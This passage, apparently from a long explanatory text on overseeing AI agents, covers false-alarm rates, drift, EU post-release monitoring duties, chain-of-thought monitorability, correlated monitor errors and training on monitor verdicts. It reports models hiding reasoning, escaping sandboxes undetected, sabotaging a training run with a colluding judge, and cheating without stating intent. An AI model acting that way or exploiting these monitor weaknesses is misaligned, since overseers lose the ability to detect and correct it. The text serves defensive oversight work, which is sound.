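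For half the alarms to be correct, the monitor would have to flag only about one harmless action in 10,500. Few monitors are that good, but engineers can also raise the share of correct alarms by monitoring fewer actions. Suppose 20,000 of the million actions are refunds above $200, and these include 80 of the 100 harmful ones. A monitor with the same error rates that checks only these refunds raises 76 true alarms and 199 false ones, so 28% of its alarms are correct. However, the other 20 harmful actions go unmonitored.

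If the shop suspends a customer's account because of one alarm alone, it is almost certainly accusing an innocent person, since the same numbers imply that more than 99% of flagged actions are harmless. The shop might defend the suspension by saying that its monitor wrongly flags only 1% of harmless actions, but that does not make it 99% certain that a flagged action is harmful.

Governments have made accusations on evidence of this kind. Between 2013 and 2015, a computer system in Michigan accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that the system had made without human involvement, and reversed 93% of them. By then it had taken money from some people's wages and tax refunds. The system also treated ordinary discrepancies in people's records as dishonesty, so the rarity of fraud wasn't the only problem.

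A shop can reasonably hold a refund for an hour when a monitor raises an alarm, because it can easily reverse the hold. Before it accuses anyone of fraud, it should have evidence that doesn't come from the monitor, such as the payment record. The accused person should be able to find out what the monitor flagged, how often it is wrong about similar cases, and what the reviewer looked at.

### Drift

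A system's failure rate can change after release even if nobody touches the system. Say the refund agent gets 1% of clothing returns wrong and 10% of electronics returns. In the shop's tests, nine returns in ten were clothing, so the agent's overall error rate was

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

After Christmas, half the returns are electronics, and the rate rises to 5.5%. The tests were accurate for the earlier mix of requests, but that mix has changed. Engineers call changes like this drift. Drift can also happen because the shop changes its returns policy, the developer updates the model, or fraudsters find a new trick.

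The shop can look for drift by having someone check a random sample of returns each week. At a 1.9% error rate, a sample of 500 should contain about 9.5 errors, with a standard deviation of

√(500 × 0.019 × 0.981) ≈ 3.1

A common rule is to investigate when the count is more than three standard deviations above the average, which here means 19 errors or more. Chance alone would produce a count that high about once in five years. If the error rate is 5.5%, the count has about a 96% chance of reaching 19 in the first week.

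Monitors go out of date too. Help Net Security describes an analysis by researchers at Oxford University and the nonprofit SaferAI, who applied safety methods from industries such as aviation to a typical AI company. When the company replaces a model, the monitor keeps comparing the new model's behavior with what was normal for the old one until somebody updates its rules. Staff also tend to remove rules that have never flagged anything real. This saves reviewers' time, but a rule against a rare disaster should flag nothing in most years. If agents write much of a company's code and tests, their consistent mistakes can end up in the tests that should catch them.

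The tests that developers run before a release also become outdated because newer models are better at recognising them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Old tests can still be useful for a time. In a study OpenAI cites, models that did better on a test also tended to do better in real use, although most of them often recognised the test.

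### The EU's duty to keep watching

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that put high-risk AI systems on the market to monitor them after release under a documented plan. The company must actively collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, and use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act. Where relevant, it must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. Monitoring should be proportionate to the risk.

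Deployers must also watch how the system works in practice, tell the supplier about problems, and stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. They generally have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A supplier that finds its system no longer complies must correct, disable or withdraw it.

These duties also make the reporting deadlines more effective, because a company that must analyse its data is less likely to remain unaware of an incident. But Article 72 doesn't specify how many cases to sample or how large a change requires action, so a company could comply with a weak plan. It also doesn't cover general-purpose models as such. The voluntary code of practice includes post-release monitoring by developers of the most capable ones.

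### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

AISI uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence (full definition in AISI's *Technical primer*, 2026). Much of that evidence has come from the chain of thought. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI describe reading the chain of thought as an effective way to detect misbehaviour, but warn that larger models or changes in training could make it less effective.

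This kind of monitoring depends on several conditions being met in sequence, such as the model writing down the reasoning that matters and the monitor recognising the harm in it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five such conditions and proposes an indicator for each. If several indicators show a problem, monitoring first broke down at the earliest failed condition. An engineer could use this to avoid spending months improving a monitor that never receives the relevant reasoning.

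In December 2026 AISI reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected in May. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

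AISI also tested models in simulated sandboxes with a monitor that had access only to their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure comes from a pre-release version with its safeguards off and excludes the many runs in which the model refused to try, so it doesn't show how often the public version would escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

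*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, offers some reasons for the trend. The study examines how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they do write. Models reason better without writing if they are better at predicting text after their first stage of training, or if they have certain designs. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write. Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

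Models' control over their written reasoning has grown very quickly. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 Thinking changed its reasoning as instructed only 1.7% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. OpenAI had earlier found that models were surprisingly bad at this and called it good news for monitoring, but developers can no longer rely on that finding.

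However, a model that can control its reasoning won't necessarily use that ability to hide something. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on the task and on how the researchers measured it. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors. It also reports that developers can sometimes replace a larger model that writes little reasoning with a smaller one that writes more and performs as well. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power to run, so a company that handles millions of requests a day has a reason to prefer the larger one.

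Giving a monitor more to read can make it miss more violations. In an AISI security simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain the result. The reasoning may have contained a plausible excuse. Human reviewers have a similar weakness. They tend to accept an agent's own account of the code it has written, according to Help Net Security's article. Other studies have found that reading the reasoning helps, so a developer needs to test its own monitor with and without it.

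AISI also suggested that the two models, which came from the same family, may have had similar blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily required AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, and AISI thought this made its evaluation less effective.

### What a second check adds

A company with two monitors can raise an alarm if either flags an action, which reduces misses, or only if both do, which reduces false alarms. The table applies both rules to the million actions above. Each monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

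| | One monitor | Either flags | Both flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful actions caught, out of 100** | 95 | 99.8 | 90.3 |
| **False alarms** | 9,999 | 19,898 | 100 |
| **Chance that an alarm is correct** | 0.9% | 0.5% | 47% |

The results are much worse if the errors have a common cause. Take two checks that each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, both miss the same action 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. Now suppose that 30% of each check's misses have a cause that defeats both. Perhaps neither can read text inside images. Reliability engineers estimate the chance that both miss as

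βm + ((1 − β)m)²

where m is each check's miss rate and β is the share of misses with a common cause. Here this is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.07² = 0.0349, or about 3.5%.

Adding a third check with the same weakness lowers the figure only to 3.03%, and no number of such checks could get it below 3%. Halving the common causes, so that β is 15%, would lower the figure for two checks to 2.2%. Giving one of the two checks a way to read images would therefore be better than adding a third that can't. The first Ariane 5 was an extreme case of this problem, because its standby computer ran the same faulty calculation as the main one.

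Common causes harm accused people even more. If 30% of the monitors' false alarms have a common cause, the rule that both must flag an action produces about 3,050 false alarms instead of 100, and the chance that an alarm is correct falls from 47% to about 3%. For example, if a computer security teacher asks questions that look like an attacker's, both monitors might flag them every week, and ten of those alarms would be hardly better evidence than one.

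### How often models make the same mistakes

In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found evidence that programmers working separately make similar mistakes. They had 27 programmers independently write a program to the same specification. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

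Language models have more in common than those programmers did, because developers train them on much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but large, accurate models from different companies also made very similar mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

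These studies don't provide a value for β. They mostly used test questions with fixed answers, and two models that choose the same wrong answer may still notice different signs of fraud. A company can measure the overlap directly by planting harmful actions and counting the ones that both monitors miss. If it plants 1,000 and each monitor misses 100, independent monitors should both miss about ten. If they both miss 35, the company has reason to look for a common cause. Planting only 100 wouldn't be enough, because the difference between one shared miss and three or four could easily be luck.

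### A reviewer that didn't propose the action

DeBardeleben's accountability asymmetry is a reason not to rely on an agent's own restraint. He proposes what he calls engineered heterogeneity, in which the process proposing an action is not its only reviewer. At the shop, one component could propose a refund, and another, with access to the order records, could look for reasons to refuse it. A third could refer large refunds to a manager, and the component that makes the payment could do nothing else. An auditor would later review the whole series of refunds. Each increase in the approval limit, from $200 to $300 and then to $500, might have had a good reason, but the auditor could see that the shop had gradually given up most of its control.

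Running the same model twice adds little assurance. DeBardeleben wants the reviewer to have a different task or independent information, and sometimes a completely different implementation. He cites simulations by Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and an AI judge that read the record declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection. He recommends using models from several developers, but warns that this doesn't guarantee independence, since similar training produces similar failures.

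He also acknowledges that the components may all depend on the same misleading information or the same faulty tool, that an attacker could compromise several of them, and that a capable enough agent might learn to manipulate the reviewers. The design means that more things have to go wrong before a harmful action gets through unnoticed, but it can't guarantee that an action is safe.

If that is the aim, the best second check may not be a language model at all. A short program that compares each refund with the price in the order system would catch the $450 refund, and no persuasive story from a customer or an agent could change its result. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger whom Inc. Russia quotes, likewise prefers detailed records of network traffic to AI monitors. The program would not catch a customer who lies about a broken headset, which a language model might notice, so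 the two checks have different weaknesses. Even so, both would be wrong if the order system contained the wrong price.

### Training a model on its monitor's verdicts

A developer with a good monitor will be tempted to use it in training by lowering the model's score whenever the monitor flags an action. This will probably improve the model's behavior, but it will also make the monitor a less reliable measure of that behavior.

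Suppose a model takes 1,000 harmful actions per million and the monitor catches 950 of them. The developer then trains the model on the monitor's verdicts, which removes nine-tenths of those 950 but none of the other 50, because the monitor never flagged them.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful actions the monitor catches** | 950 | 95 |
| **Harmful actions it misses** | 50 | 50 |
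| **Total** | 1,000 | 145 |
| **Share caught** | 95% | 66% |

The model is almost seven times safer, but alarms have fallen tenfold, so anyone who judges the model by its alarms will overestimate the improvement. If the developer continues training until the alarms stop, the model will look perfect by that measure but still take 50 harmful actions per million. This happens without any attempt by the model to deceive, because training removes only the harmful behavior that the monitor can detect.

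The model may also learn to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks and lowered its reward when a monitor found plans to cheat in its chain of thought. A little of this training helped, but with more of it the model still cheated at a significant rate and no longer wrote down its intention, so the monitor missed it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists pressure from monitors among several causes of unreadable reasoning. Another cause is accidentally giving the reasoning to a grader that should see only the answer.

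Here the internal and external routes interfere with each other. Training a model on a monitor's verdicts is part of the internal route, and using that monitor to check the model is part of the external one. The more a developer trains on the verdicts, the less it can learn from the monitor's checks. A developer can cause a milder form of this problem without training on the verdicts. OpenAI tracks its monitors' flags during training and uses them to help decide whether to continue or change a training run. That is sensible, but a team that repeatedly changed the training until the flags disappeared would also be selecting models that its monitors can't catch.

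A developer can reduce the interference by using some monitors for training and keeping others only for checking. OpenAI scores confessions separately from answers for a similar reason. How much a second monitor adds also depends on whether it fails for the same reasons as the first. If a monitor kept out of training misses 10% of harmful actions independently of the first, it will catch about 45 of the 50 that remain. If it closely resembles the first, it may catch hardly any.

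When a court or regulator hears that a monitor has gone a year without raising a serious alarm about a model, it should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model on verdicts from that monitor or a similar one. Few outsiders could find this out, so the developer should record which monitors it used in training, in a log it can't quietly change. The developer should also be ready to justify keeping a monitor out of training, because training on its verdicts could have prevented some of the harmful actions it catches.
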